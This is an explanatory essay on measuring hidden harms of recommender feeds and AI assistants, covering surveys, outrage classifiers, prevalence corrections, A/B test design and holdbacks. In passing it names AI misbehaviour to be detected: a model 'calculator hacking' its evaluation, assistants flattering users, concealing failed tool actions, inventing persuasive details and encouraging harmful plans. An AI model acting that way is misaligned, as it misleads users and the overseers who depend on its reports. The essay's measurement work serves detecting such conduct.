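For each entry, the team records how it will recognize the behaviour and how often it expects to see it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues finalized their graders and forecasts before looking at the held-out results for GPT-5.4, which revealed the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. A behaviour that no test produced stays on the list, with the highest rate that the tests could not rule out. If 10,000 prompts resembling real use never produce the behaviour, the team records "up to 0.03 per cent".

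## Choosing measures the system is not trained on

Each behaviour on the pre-launch list needs a measure other than the score used in training, which cannot reveal it. Suppose replies rise by 5 per cent after a launch. Friends may be sharing more news worth answering, or strangers may be insulting one another more. The reply count is the same either way, and collecting more replies doesn't help because each is just as ambiguous. To tell the two cases apart, the team has to measure something else, such as what readers think of the posts or how many posts are insults.

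*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) proposes that platforms check whether changes that raised engagement also raised satisfaction in surveys, and rely less on engagement if the two tend to move in opposite directions. This is difficult because surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than clicks.

### Asking people

In an in-feed survey, a platform asks a random sample of users about a post or video they have just seen. Random sampling is an advantage over clicks, most of which come from a small fraction of users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which were already using such surveys.

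Survey answers depend heavily on wording. Participants had often found that asking people whether a post angers them gets different answers from asking whether it would anger others. People also rarely give anything but a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube once offered options from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding". Some platforms tried different wordings until they found a question whose answers agreed with their existing quality scores. That may help justify demoting a kind of post, but it makes the survey a poor check on those scores.

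Many people ignore surveys, and those who answer may not be typical. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe how they handled this at Meta. They asked about randomly chosen videos, including ones the viewer had skipped, and gave more weight to answers from kinds of users who rarely respond, based on age, region, activity and time on the platform. Weighting cannot correct for traits the company did not record, such as mood. If people in a bad mood dismiss the question, the results will be too positive in every age group. The team also asked immediately after the video, which reduces forgetting but lets the viewer's passing mood affect the answer.

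Another kind of question asks for a stated preference about a single item, such as whether the person wants more posts like it. The Twitter audit described earlier used this kind of question, which helps distinguish what people want from what they react to, since a reader can reply furiously to a post and still wish it hadn't appeared. Such questions work less well when the harm comes from the combination of items, because somebody might want each of fifty diet videos and still regret having watched fifty.

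A question asked right after an assistant gives advice comes too soon to measure whether the advice was good. A user who asks whether to lend money to a cousin can judge the tone of the answer at once, but can judge the advice only once it's clear whether the cousin will repay the loan. Asking days later also gives the user's mood from the conversation time to pass. Meta has surveyed people about what they experienced over the previous seven days, including bullying and misinformation. In a 2020 experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common, an improvement that a count of incidents would have missed.

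Delay makes low response rates worse. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news service that cut its weekly surveys to one question per topic and still got very few responses. Recruited volunteers are more reliable but cost more and may not resemble ordinary users.

Broad questions about people's lives have a different weakness, in that ranking changes barely affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the typical effect on well-being or polarization is below 0.05 standard deviations. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had its "meaningful social interactions" feed and a group that had gone six months without it. A team relying on that survey alone would have found no problem with the change, which European political parties were soon complaining about.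 One platform advised the workshop that "a narrow scope works": a company can measurably reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but it will struggle to raise their general well-being.

### Return visits and complaints

The number of people still using a product months later is harder to inflate with simple tricks than today's clicks are. Facebook once removed several quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and grown. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong ranking in both cases.

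Return visits take time to measure, and the company will have launched many other versions in the meantime. They are also ambiguous, because people come back out of habit or because their friends are there, as well as out of satisfaction. And most companies already treat return visits as a goal, so they are seldom independent of what the system is trained on.

Complaints are easy to collect and often identify exactly what went wrong, so they are good for finding places to look. They are a bad basis for estimating prevalence, because few people complain and some report posts to silence opponents. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. In a survey of 300 American adults for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), 44 per cent did not know that YouTube's "Not interested" button existed. Users flattered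 by an assistant also have no reason to complain, and may give a thumbs-up to a harmful conversation.

### Building an outrage classifier

A classifier, a program that assigns labels, can label every post in a feed, including those that nobody answers a survey about. Brady, Doyle and colleagues describe one such classifier pipeline in the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They built and compared three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders write their own ranking programs, during the eight weeks around the 2024 US presidential election.

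The researchers collected about 20 million public posts and filtered out spam, bots, hate speech, sexual content and anything not in English. To detect outrage, they used Perspective API, a Google tool built by training a language model on online conversations that people had annotated. It estimates the probability that a human rater would apply a given label to a text. The researchers counted a post as outrage if the probability for that label was above 0.5. A higher cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses. They also sampled about 100,000 posts a day from the whole network to compare each feed with what people were posting.

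To build tools for three other labels (language about social groups, moral language and emotional language), the researchers trained models on lists of a few hundred words of each kind and used the models to score a vocabulary of 72,287 words. Then 1,200 people rated 1,200 new words, and the models' scores matched these ratings about as closely as an average rater's matched the other raters'.

The tools did less well on whole posts. Two researchers hand-coded 150 posts for each label, half of which the tool had flagged. The moral tool matched the human coding 82 per cent of the time and the emotional tool 76 per cent, both above the required 70 per cent. The tool for social groups matched it only 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would score about 50. A classifier can evidently match people on single words but fail on the posts that contain them, so the hand check has to use the same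 unit as the final count.

The researchers replaced the failed tool with a language model prompted with a definition and some examples. It scored 80 per cent on a hand-coded sample, and they used it to relabel every post. Judging by the new labels, the old tool had understated how much the engagement-based feed amplified such posts. The 80 per cent may be a little high, since the examples in the prompt came from the same sample. The hand-coding left out the outrage label, so a team worried about outrage should check that label first.

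Labels can mislead in other ways. Perspective's toxicity label caught a delighted but very profane post about an improvement to 3D software. Under a label for constructive posts, the engagement-based feed appeared to contain slightly more of them than a feed designed to promote them. Brady and colleagues found that about 10 per cent of these "constructive" posts also counted as moral outrage, typically because a reasoned argument contained one indignant sentence. When they removed those posts, the difference shrank. Without a separate outrage label, they would have counted some of the extra outrage as better discussion.

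An outside tool can also disappear. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day of service and offers no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the closure as a lesson about the infrastructure researchers use for measurement. A company that keeps its own hand-labelled posts can compare an old and a new classifier on them. Otherwise, it won't know whether a jump in scores in January reflects angrier users or a different tool.

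### Correcting the count

Even a good classifier gives the wrong prevalence when the behaviour is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of outrage posts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other posts that it correctly leaves alone. Take 10,000 posts, of which 2 per cent express outrage, and a tool with 80 per cent sensitivity and 98 per cent specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
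|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No outrage | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 356 | 9,644 | 10,000 |

The tool flags 3.56 per cent of posts, nearly twice the true figure, and only 160 of the 356 flags (45 per cent) are correct. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are far more ordinary posts that the tool could flag by mistake.

A formula known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives step by step, works backwards from the flag rate:

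true prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0156 / 0.78 = 2 per cent. The correction matters for trends as well as levels. If outrage doubled to 4 per cent, the flag rate would rise only from 3.56 to 5.12 per cent, an increase of 44 per cent.

The formula gives the true prevalence only if the two error rates are right. Suppose the team measures specificity on 500 hand-labelled ordinary posts and gets 98 per cent. The true value could easily lie between 96.8 and 99.2 per cent, and over that range the corrected prevalence runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. If the flag rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate, the corrected prevalence is negative, which *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists among the method's main limitations. Measuring sensitivity also takes a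 lot of labelling. At 2 per cent prevalence, people have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen posts to find 100 real outrage posts. Checking 75 posts that the tool didn't flag would find, on average, a third of one missed post.

Low sensitivity is especially dangerous when the tool finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge meant to catch faults in assistants handling transactions, which detected only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. A near-zero flag rate from such a judge gives no information about the true fault rate until people independently check a sample. The rule of three doesn't help either, because the judge misses most faults.

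Comparing two versions of a system is riskier still, because the classifier may make different errors on each. Suppose a new ranker reduces outrage from 2 to 1.5 per cent but shows more calm political posts, which the classifier often mistakes for outrage, so its specificity falls to 97 per cent. The flag rate rises to 4.16 per cent. Correcting it with the old error rates gives an estimate of 2.8 per cent, so a real improvement looks like a deterioration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind in real data, when an AI judge graded two language models' answers to exam questions and the same correction was applied to both. Hand-labelling a sample from each version fixes the problem but roughly doubles the labelling bill.

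### Where averages hide harm

A well-corrected average can still hide a serious problem. For example, 5 per cent of a million users might say that a product left them feeling worse. If that figure triples to 15 per cent among the 10,000 most vulnerable people after a launch and falls to 4.9 per cent among the rest, the average is still 5.0 per cent.

Platform staff at the 2024 workshop disagreed about how common such splits are. Several frequently saw large differences by country, age or amount of use, while others found most changes fairly uniform. Since nobody can know in advance which sort of change a launch will be, a few groups deserve their own figures every time:

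- The heaviest users see the most of whatever the system promotes, and their behaviour makes up much of the training data. YouTube has accordingly tested a change aimed at the 5 per cent of users most exposed to unhealthy content, instead of at the average user.
- New users have short histories, so the system knows least about them, and they may leave before any long-run measure includes them. They can also change the totals by themselves. On Bluesky, people who joined after 1 September 2024 wrote posts with a higher average outrage score than earlier members did (0.269 against 0.244), which would have raised outrage even with an unchanged ranker.
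- Minors may not report problems in the usual ways. Internal Meta documents cited in a Massachusetts lawsuit found that young users rarely changed their settings.
- People in distress may react badly to content that is harmless to others, as when someone with an eating disorder gets a feed full of diet videos.

The last group is the hardest to identify. Inferring distress from private behaviour is intrusive and often wrong, so a company may do better to ask volunteers, or to use coarse signs such as a sudden rise in use late at night. The team should decide who belongs to each group before the launch, because a new version may turn ordinary users into heavy ones. Small groups need extra survey invitations, because if 10,000 people answer and 1 per cent belong to the group, its result is based on only 100 answers. A team that checks twenty groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level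 should expect about one false alarm.

### When Meta's survey became part of the ranking

In January 2026, Meta described how it uses survey answers to rank Reels, Facebook's short videos. Every day, it asks people in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Meta first learned from the survey that its existing rules for guessing people's interests were poor. When the rules predicted a match, the viewer agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time.

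Meta then trained a small model to predict the answers, reduced to yes or no. Its inputs include the main ranker's predictions about actions such as liking and watching. The ranking system modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and moves down those with a low one. The share of predicted matches that viewers confirmed rose to 63.2 per cent. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings increased by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent, engagement rose by 5.2 per cent, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34 per cent.

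This result is good for viewers because real people gave the higher ratings. A company that collected such answers and refused to use them would be knowingly serving a worse feed. A 15-day Facebook test in 2020 also supports using such answers. Ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12 per cent. *USM* (2024) proposes the same approach for bad experiences, and Cunningham and colleagues name wider use of item surveys as one of the two most promising near-term steps for platforms.

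But the survey that exposed the faulty rules can no longer do the same for the model that replaced them, because that model is designed to produce high ratings. A rise in ratings could come from better matching, from favouring the sort of video that people rate generously, or from narrowing viewers' interests until they are easy to match. The question is also unsuited to detecting outrage, since an angry partisan may sincerely answer that an angry partisan video matches their interests "a great deal". In addition, the ranker uses predicted answers, which can correlate only weakly with real ones. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) recommends continually comparing such predictions with real answers, which reveals when the predictions are poor but not when the question itself fails to measure something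 important.

The same thing happened with the question that Bakhshi and colleagues studied, which asked viewers how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. Adding the answers to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78 to 83 per cent, while answers about interests or time well spent made no significant difference. That makes the question attractive for ranking but one of the weaker candidates for an independent check, because it asks about the outcome the company wants. When the team used it to rank videos for 14 days, clicks on "Not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent, but the ranking model had taken negative feedback as an input. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show longer-run value to users.

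### Keeping some measures in reserve

A measure kept out of the ranking formula can still become a target, because companies also use measures to set team goals and decide launches. Using a measure to decide launches makes it a target for the slowest of the three optimizers. Suppose a company tests twenty equally good versions and ships the one with the best survey result. Chance alone will put the winner's result, on average, almost 1.9 standard errors above its true value. A new survey would remove that error, but over many launches the company would still favor versions that happen to suit the survey question.

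It is sensible to keep a few measures out of both training and launch decisions. A feed company might train on interest surveys, base launch decisions on usage and "worth your time" ratings, and reserve a sample of posts hand-coded for outrage and a question asked of heavy users a week later. A separate team would check the reserved measures on a fixed schedule. If a result is bad, the company would investigate the cause rather than search for a version of the system that scores better.

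This has drawbacks. The company tries users' patience by asking for answers that never improve their recommendations. A harmful version may stay live until the next reading. If the harm is serious, the company should withdraw that version, even though doing so turns the reserved measure into a launch criterion. After this has happened a few times, the measure needs a replacement, which has no history to compare against. No replacement is fully independent, either. Answers to Bakhshi and colleagues' question about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about time well spent and 0.58 with answers about interests, so training on one question will probably also move answers to the others somewhat in the same direction.

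## Running live experiments that can show population-wide effects

To interpret a measure of outrage or bad advice, a team needs something to compare it with. If outrage rises after a launch, an election may be the reason. An A/B test can rule that out because both groups experience the same election. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with staff from 15 platforms, reports that large platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year and that most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

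A/B tests suit changes that affect many people in much the same way, within days, and without the effects spreading from one person to another. Emergent objectives often break at least one of these conditions, and the test then gives a precise estimate that is too small or wrong. For example, OpenAI got favourable A/B test results for a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew.

### Rare harm needs very large groups

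Suppose a share p of users suffers some harm, and each group in the test has n people. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is the typical size of a gap due to chance, is √(2p(1 − p)/n). By convention, a test should raise a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed, and should catch a real change of size d 80 per cent of the time. For that, d has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the first requirement plus 0.84 for the second. Squaring gives d² = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p)/n, and so, with a little rounding,

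n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

For an outcome that affects 10 per cent of users, detecting a rise to 11 per cent takes 14,400 people per group. For a harm that affects 0.07 per cent of users, the same 10 per cent relative rise is an increase to only 0.077 per cent, and detecting it takes about 2.3 million people per group. Detecting a rise half as large takes four times as many people.

With 100,000 people per group, the team would expect 70 harmed people on the old version and 77 on the new one. The standard error of the difference is about 12 people, so the team could not distinguish the extra seven from chance variation. Even if both groups had exactly 70 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval would include a one-third increase in harm. The team could accurately report "no significant difference", but that result would not show that the launch was safe.

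Experiments need even more users when the classifier is imperfect. If it catches 80 per cent of affected users and wrongly flags one unaffected user in 1,000, the required number grows from 2.3 million to about 8 million per group.

A platform with a billion users can assign 16 million users to one test, but not to each of 10,000 tests. It has to save large tests for launches where the pre-launch list gives a specific reason to worry, or pool the results of several similar launches. It can also count a milder, more common sign of the same problem, which for an assistant might be replies that endorse a plan the user has just expressed doubts about. Because the milder sign is a proxy, the platform needs to check it occasionally against the serious cases.

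### Harm concentrated in a few people

Suppose 10 per cent of users say that a feed leaves them feeling worse. A new version raises this to 15 per cent among a vulnerable 2 per cent of users and changes nothing for anyone else. The overall figure rises from 10 to 10.1 per cent, and detecting that change would take 1.44 million people per group. If the team knows which users are vulnerable and looks only at them, it needs 576 per group. It would find that many among 28,800 users, a fiftieth of the number needed to detect the overall change.

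The field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* shows how much an average across all users can understate the effect on those who see a change. A Chinese short-video platform made videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed, and gave these reminders a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for randomly chosen users. App use in those hours rose by 14.75 per cent in the boosted group, rather than falling. But only 18.5 per cent of that group had a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2.3 per cent of the control group. For people who got one because of the boost, the estimated rise was about 93 per cent.

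The researchers divided the difference in outcomes between the whole groups by the difference in their exposure to reminders, which is valid if the boost affected people only through the reminders. They did this rather than compare people who saw a reminder with people who didn't, because those who saw one would be more likely to stay up late. As a check, they looked at users who never opened the app at night and found no effect on them.

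Sigerson and colleagues note that short tests also over-represent very active users and leave out anyone who doesn't open the app during the test. A feed that drives occasional users away could look harmless in a week-long test because few of those users appear in the data. Researchers can correct this by assigning people to test groups before they visit and continuing to count all of them, including those who never return.

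### When both groups share posts and training data

An ordinary A/B test could hardly have shown that Facebook's 2018 formula was changing what political parties wrote, because users in the test and control groups read the same parties' posts. In a hypothetical example, outrage makes up 2 per cent of a feed, and a new ranker adds one percentage point by choosing angrier existing posts. Once everyone is on the ranker, authors notice what spreads and adapt, which adds four more points and brings the total to 7 per cent. A small test before the full launch would have measured only the first of those five points.

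If the ranker is tested on half of the users, authors get half the reward for anger. Assuming they respond half as much, they add two percentage points of outrage to both groups' feeds, so the new feed contains 5 per cent outrage and the old one 4. The test shows a rise of one point, but the full launch will add five. A test on 1 per cent or 90 per cent of users would also show one point, because the authors' response raises outrage equally in both groups and cancels out when they are compared.

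The two versions usually learn from the same logs as well. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". If 1 per cent of users get a new ranker, 99 per cent of the data it trains on comes from people using the old one, so a tendency that would grow with each round of retraining barely develops. Brennan and colleagues argue that a test should keep the feedback loop within each version and cut the loops between versions. One way is to train each version only on its own users' data, but a recommender with less data performs worse, and the smaller group's version may be affected more. Comparing two groups of equal size, and leaving everyone else out of the comparison, avoids that imbalance.

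### Randomizing clusters and regions

In a cluster-randomized test, the platform sorts users into groups whose members interact mostly with each other and assigns each whole group to one version. Most of a person's friends are then on the same version, and an author whose readers are mostly in a group with the new ranking experiences nearly its full effect.

The price is statistical. People in a cluster resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information than a stranger would. The number of users needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

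design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of people in a cluster and r is the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With clusters of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The test that needed 14,400 people per group would then need about 158,000. At the same correlation, the test for the rare harm would need 25 million.

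Larger clusters leak less but require more users for the same precision. However many people a cluster contains, it provides at most as much information as 1/r independent people, where r is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster. At a correlation of 0.01, a region with a million users provides about as much information as 100 unrelated individuals. The 14,400-person test would need 144 such regions in each group, and adding users to the regions would not reduce that number. Regional tests can therefore detect large changes but rarely small ones, although pairing similar regions and adjusting for their levels before the test helps.

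No boundary between treated and control groups is perfect. Brennan and colleagues analysed a Google test in which randomly chosen countries got a recommender that boosted recently published content. Among the control countries, those whose users had more content in common with the treated countries engaged more with recent content during the test, probably because the shared recommender learned from the treated countries' data what to show elsewhere. The analysis compares countries before and during the test, and the researchers concede that it isn't fully rigorous.

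A platform can give the new version to 10 per cent of users in some regions and 90 per cent in others, then compare only the people who didn't get it. If they differ between the two sets of regions, the new version is affecting people who don't have it, and an ordinary test of that change can't be trusted. Platforms use such designs. *Measurement and analysis of predictive feed ranking models on Instagram*, an @Scale conference talk, covers country-level tests, tests on separate parts of the social graph, and experiments on authors.

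### Randomizing authors

The direct way to test how the new formula affects what authors write is to randomize authors. The platform uses the new formula to rank posts by some authors, for all readers, and compares what the two groups of authors publish over the following months. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) explains that a test on users can't measure effects on creators, because both groups of users share the same creators.

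Creators compete for the same places in the feed, so a gain for one can be a loss for another. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) measured the error this causes in experiments, using about a million promoted videos on Weixin Channels, the short-video service inside China's largest messaging app. They formed three separate groups, each with its own viewers and creators. The first group used only the new promotion algorithm, and the second used only the old one. In the third, the new algorithm promoted half the creators and the old algorithm promoted the rest, as in a normal creator test.

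In the mixed world, videos under the new algorithm took 56 per cent of the views instead of 50, and reached different kinds of viewers. On one of three engagement measures, the new algorithm appeared significantly better in the simple comparison but was significantly worse in the two separate worlds. Zhan and colleagues then built a model of which video would have won each slot if every creator had been under the same algorithm, and its estimates came close to those from the separate worlds. Such a model corrects for competition between existing videos, but it can't predict how creators would change what they make.

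Splitting viewers and creators into separate worlds is the cleanest design, but it alters the product by limiting the content each viewer can see. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Snap in which two groups, each with 10 per cent of viewers, had the same ranking policy. One group could see content from 70 per cent of creators and the other from only 10 per cent. The second group spent 12.3 per cent less time on new and little-known content and completed 19.0 per cent fewer views of it. With 2 per cent of viewers and 2 per cent of creators, the losses were 29.8 and 41.8 per cent. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large.

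When both arms are equally small, most of this loss cancels out of the comparison, but the test still measures a worse version of the platform. Creators in the cell with 10 per cent of creators and viewers also submitted 2.4 per cent less than creators with a larger audience, which matters in a test of how creators react to a ranker. In Shen and colleagues' model, each arm needs 47 per cent of all creators and viewers to keep the loss of view time below 5 per cent, so a platform could run only one such test at a time. On a network built around friends, random isolation would also hide many of each person's friends, so clusters are the better choice there.

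### Changes that take months

In one experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing deliberately made its search results worse. People at first worked harder at refining their queries, which could have looked like higher engagement in a short test. They then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

Complete reversals like this seem to be uncommon. The workshop's participants thought so, and in a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. But the participants named changes to content quality signals as one of the exceptions, and those are the changes most likely to matter here. Two months may also be too short to reveal some reversals. When Facebook cut the number of notifications, time spent fell at first and was higher than in the control group only after a year.

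Effects can also grow over time without reversing. The workshop's participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining difference keeps halving every month, a two-week test would measure a little over a quarter of the final effect, and a three-month test would measure seven-eighths.

Simply running the test for longer doesn't isolate what people have learned. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) faced this at Google and describe their solution in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads altogether. During a test, showing more ads changes clicks immediately, and that immediate effect shifts with the season and with other updates. The shifts can be larger than the slow change in people's habits. Their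 design adds two periods in which both groups get the same thing:

1. In the pre-period, both groups see the normal number of ads. Any difference between them reveals a fault in the set-up.
2. In the treatment period, usually about three months, one group sees the new version and the other the old. The same people, identified by browser cookies, stay in the same groups.
3. In the post-period, both groups see the old version again. Because they now get identical treatment, any difference must come from what the treatment period did to them.

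Suppose that in the post-period the first group clicks on 2.7 per cent of ads and the second on 3.0 per cent. Both groups see the same ads on the same dates, so the gap measures a difference in their habits.

This method gives an answer only at the end, so the researchers added a second experiment to track the effect as it developed. Each day they drew a fresh random sample from users who normally got the old version and showed them the new one for that day only. They then compared this sample with people who had seen the new version for weeks. Both groups see the same thing that day and differ only in their past, so the comparison gives a daily measure of the effect. Across ten changes, people's willingness to click moved along a smooth curve towards a new level. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that it depended mainly on the quality of the ads they had seen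 or clicked before. Google later halved the number of ads in mobile search over two years.

A feed company could use the same design to test whether a ranker changes people's tastes, but personalization complicates the comparison after treatment ends. In the sleep-reminder experiment, night-time use in the treated group was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after the boost ended. The recommender had apparently learned from the campaign, and users' feeds now contained more games and anime and less news, so returning to the old formula didn't restore their old feeds. After treatment ends, the company should show both groups the same unpersonalized selection to separate changes in people's tastes from changes in what the ranker has learned about them.

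Many companies would rather predict long-term effects than wait for them, so they build a surrogate index, a formula that uses first-week measurements to forecast a later outcome, such as use in six months. The formula assumes that those measurements capture every way the change being tested affects the later outcome. But *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that people often stay exposed to a change after the short test ends, so it can go on affecting them. The formula also fails if teams start optimizing for it. Sigerson and colleagues describe a platform that finds a link between activity on day 7 and day 60, then breaks it by sending everyone a notification every seven days. And because companies stop obviously bad tests early, they have little data on how harmful changes develop. A surrogate index can help choose between harmless versions, but its forecast is weak evidence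 that a suspected harm won't appear.

### Holdbacks and the Twitter study

Some changes have effects too small for any single test to detect. Suppose 100 launches each raise the rare harm from the first example by 0.5 per cent. Together they raise it by about 65 per cent. Detecting the effect of one launch would take more than 900 million people per group, but detecting the total takes about 70,000. Measuring the total requires a holdback, which is a random group of users whom the company keeps on an old version for months or years. Facebook has kept a group like this away from all its experimental changes, and researchers used it as a nine-year experiment on advertising, which Collis describes in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*.

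The best-known holdback study is Twitter's own. When the company introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it left a random 1 per cent of users worldwide on the reverse-chronological feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 per cent of all other users. They counted a tweet as seen when at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second, and calculated

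amplification = (share of the ranked group who saw the tweets ÷ share of the chronological group who saw them) − 1

If 6 per cent of the ranked group and 4 per cent of the chronological group saw a party's tweets, amplification is 50 per cent.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. The ranked timeline amplified every major party, in some cases by more than 200 per cent. In six of the countries (the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada), it amplified the largest mainstream party on the right significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it was 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour. The difference in Germany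 was not significant. Parties of the far left and far right were generally amplified less than moderate ones.

Individual politicians' amplification was not significantly linked to their party. This is compatible with the result for whole parties, because audiences overlap. If two politicians each gain 100 readers, their party gains 200 if these are different people but only 100 if they are the same. The news results depended on who had rated the outlets' politics. Under one set of ratings, the timeline amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-wing outlets slightly more than left-wing ones. Under the other, it amplified partisan left-wing outlets noticeably less than most other categories.

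The gain for all parties is less striking than it looks because people in the chronological group had about 38 per cent fewer tweets on screen per day, according to an analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, so they were less likely to see almost anything. The differences between parties are harder to explain this way. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues also found greater exposure for right-leaning accounts, using data from after Twitter's change of ownership. Neither result shows that anyone at Twitter wanted this, and Huszár and colleagues did not identify the cause.

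The algorithm also affected the control group. Its members followed people who mostly used the ranked timeline, so they saw what those people found there and retweeted. If politicians had adapted their tweets to the ranker, both groups read the adapted tweets. Huszár and colleagues expect that this made the groups more alike and that their figures therefore probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment kept changing, partly in response to the experiment itself.

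Most holdbacks measure effects on readers but miss effects on authors. Facebook would have had to keep whole countries on its old formula to see how the 2018 one affected political parties' posts. A holdback also measures the total effect of many launches without showing which one is responsible. Starting a new group every six months helps, because comparing successive groups shows roughly when the change happened. Someone also has to maintain the old version, and its users go without improvements. A company should still give safety fixes, such as one for self-harm content, to everyone, even though the holdback then won't measure their effects.

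### Many measures and many false alarms

Checking more groups and more measures produces more false alarms. A team that checks 20 measures in each of 20 groups makes 400 comparisons and, at a 5 per cent significance threshold, should expect about 20 false alarms when nothing has changed. Checking the results as they come in adds more. If the team checks a single measure ten times at even intervals and stops at the first significant result, the false-alarm rate for that measure rises from 5 to about 19 per cent.

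Ignoring a real problem is just as damaging as raising a false alarm. Staff who are used to false alarms can easily dismiss a real one, especially when every engagement measure has gone up.

Pre-registration deals with both temptations. Before the test, the team writes down the behaviour it suspects, the measure and group of users it will base its decision on, how long the test will run, and what result would stop the launch. The Twitter audit in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* was pre-registered. A company can do the same by filing a dated plan with people outside the product team.

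Once the team has fixed the main measures, it is practical to correct for how many there are. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of measures. For 20 measures, this raises the 16 in the sample-size formula to about 30, so the test needs a little under twice as many people. The team can still look at other measures, but should treat a surprising result there as a reason to run a second test on new users.

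For a serious harm, the plan should also set the largest increase the company would tolerate and allow a launch only if the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. A test that is too small then delays the launch. If the plan blocked a launch only when the harm rose by a statistically significant amount, the same test could allow the launch.

### Matching the design to the suspicion

Teams often don't know which kind of interference they will face. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, propose listing the plausible kinds and choosing the design whose worst case is least bad. They scored six designs against 81 combinations of assumptions. Their method chose ordinary user randomization for an advertising dataset, clusters for a short-video dataset, and switchbacks, in which a whole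 platform alternates between versions over time, for a third dataset. The scores depend on weights they picked and interference they added artificially, so the method is more useful for exposing a team's assumptions than for choosing a design.

For the behaviours on the pre-launch list, along with three that only appear over time or across many users, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Suspected behaviour | Design | What to compare |
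|---|---|---|
| The ranker picks angrier posts | Ordinary A/B test on users | Outrage in the two feeds, with hand-checked labels |
| Authors start writing angrier posts | Clusters or regions, after a cheaper test on authors | New posts, including ones that few people saw |
| Retraining strengthens the tendency | Separate training data for each version | The trend over several retrainings |
| The feed narrows people's tastes | Pre-period, treatment and post-period | Choices from the same unpersonalized selection |
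| The feed drives some users away | A/B test lasting at least three months | Everyone assigned, including people who left |
| The assistant encourages harmful plans | A/B test with extra users from groups chosen beforehand | Replies within each group, against a fixed tolerance |
| The assistant conceals failed actions | Ordinary A/B test on users | Tool records and what the assistant told the user |
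| The assistant invents persuasive details | Ordinary A/B test on users | A random sample of claims, checked against sources |
| Many launches each do a little harm | Holdbacks, with a new group every six months | The reserved measures, on a fixed schedule |

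## Auditing what a recommender shows, from outside the company

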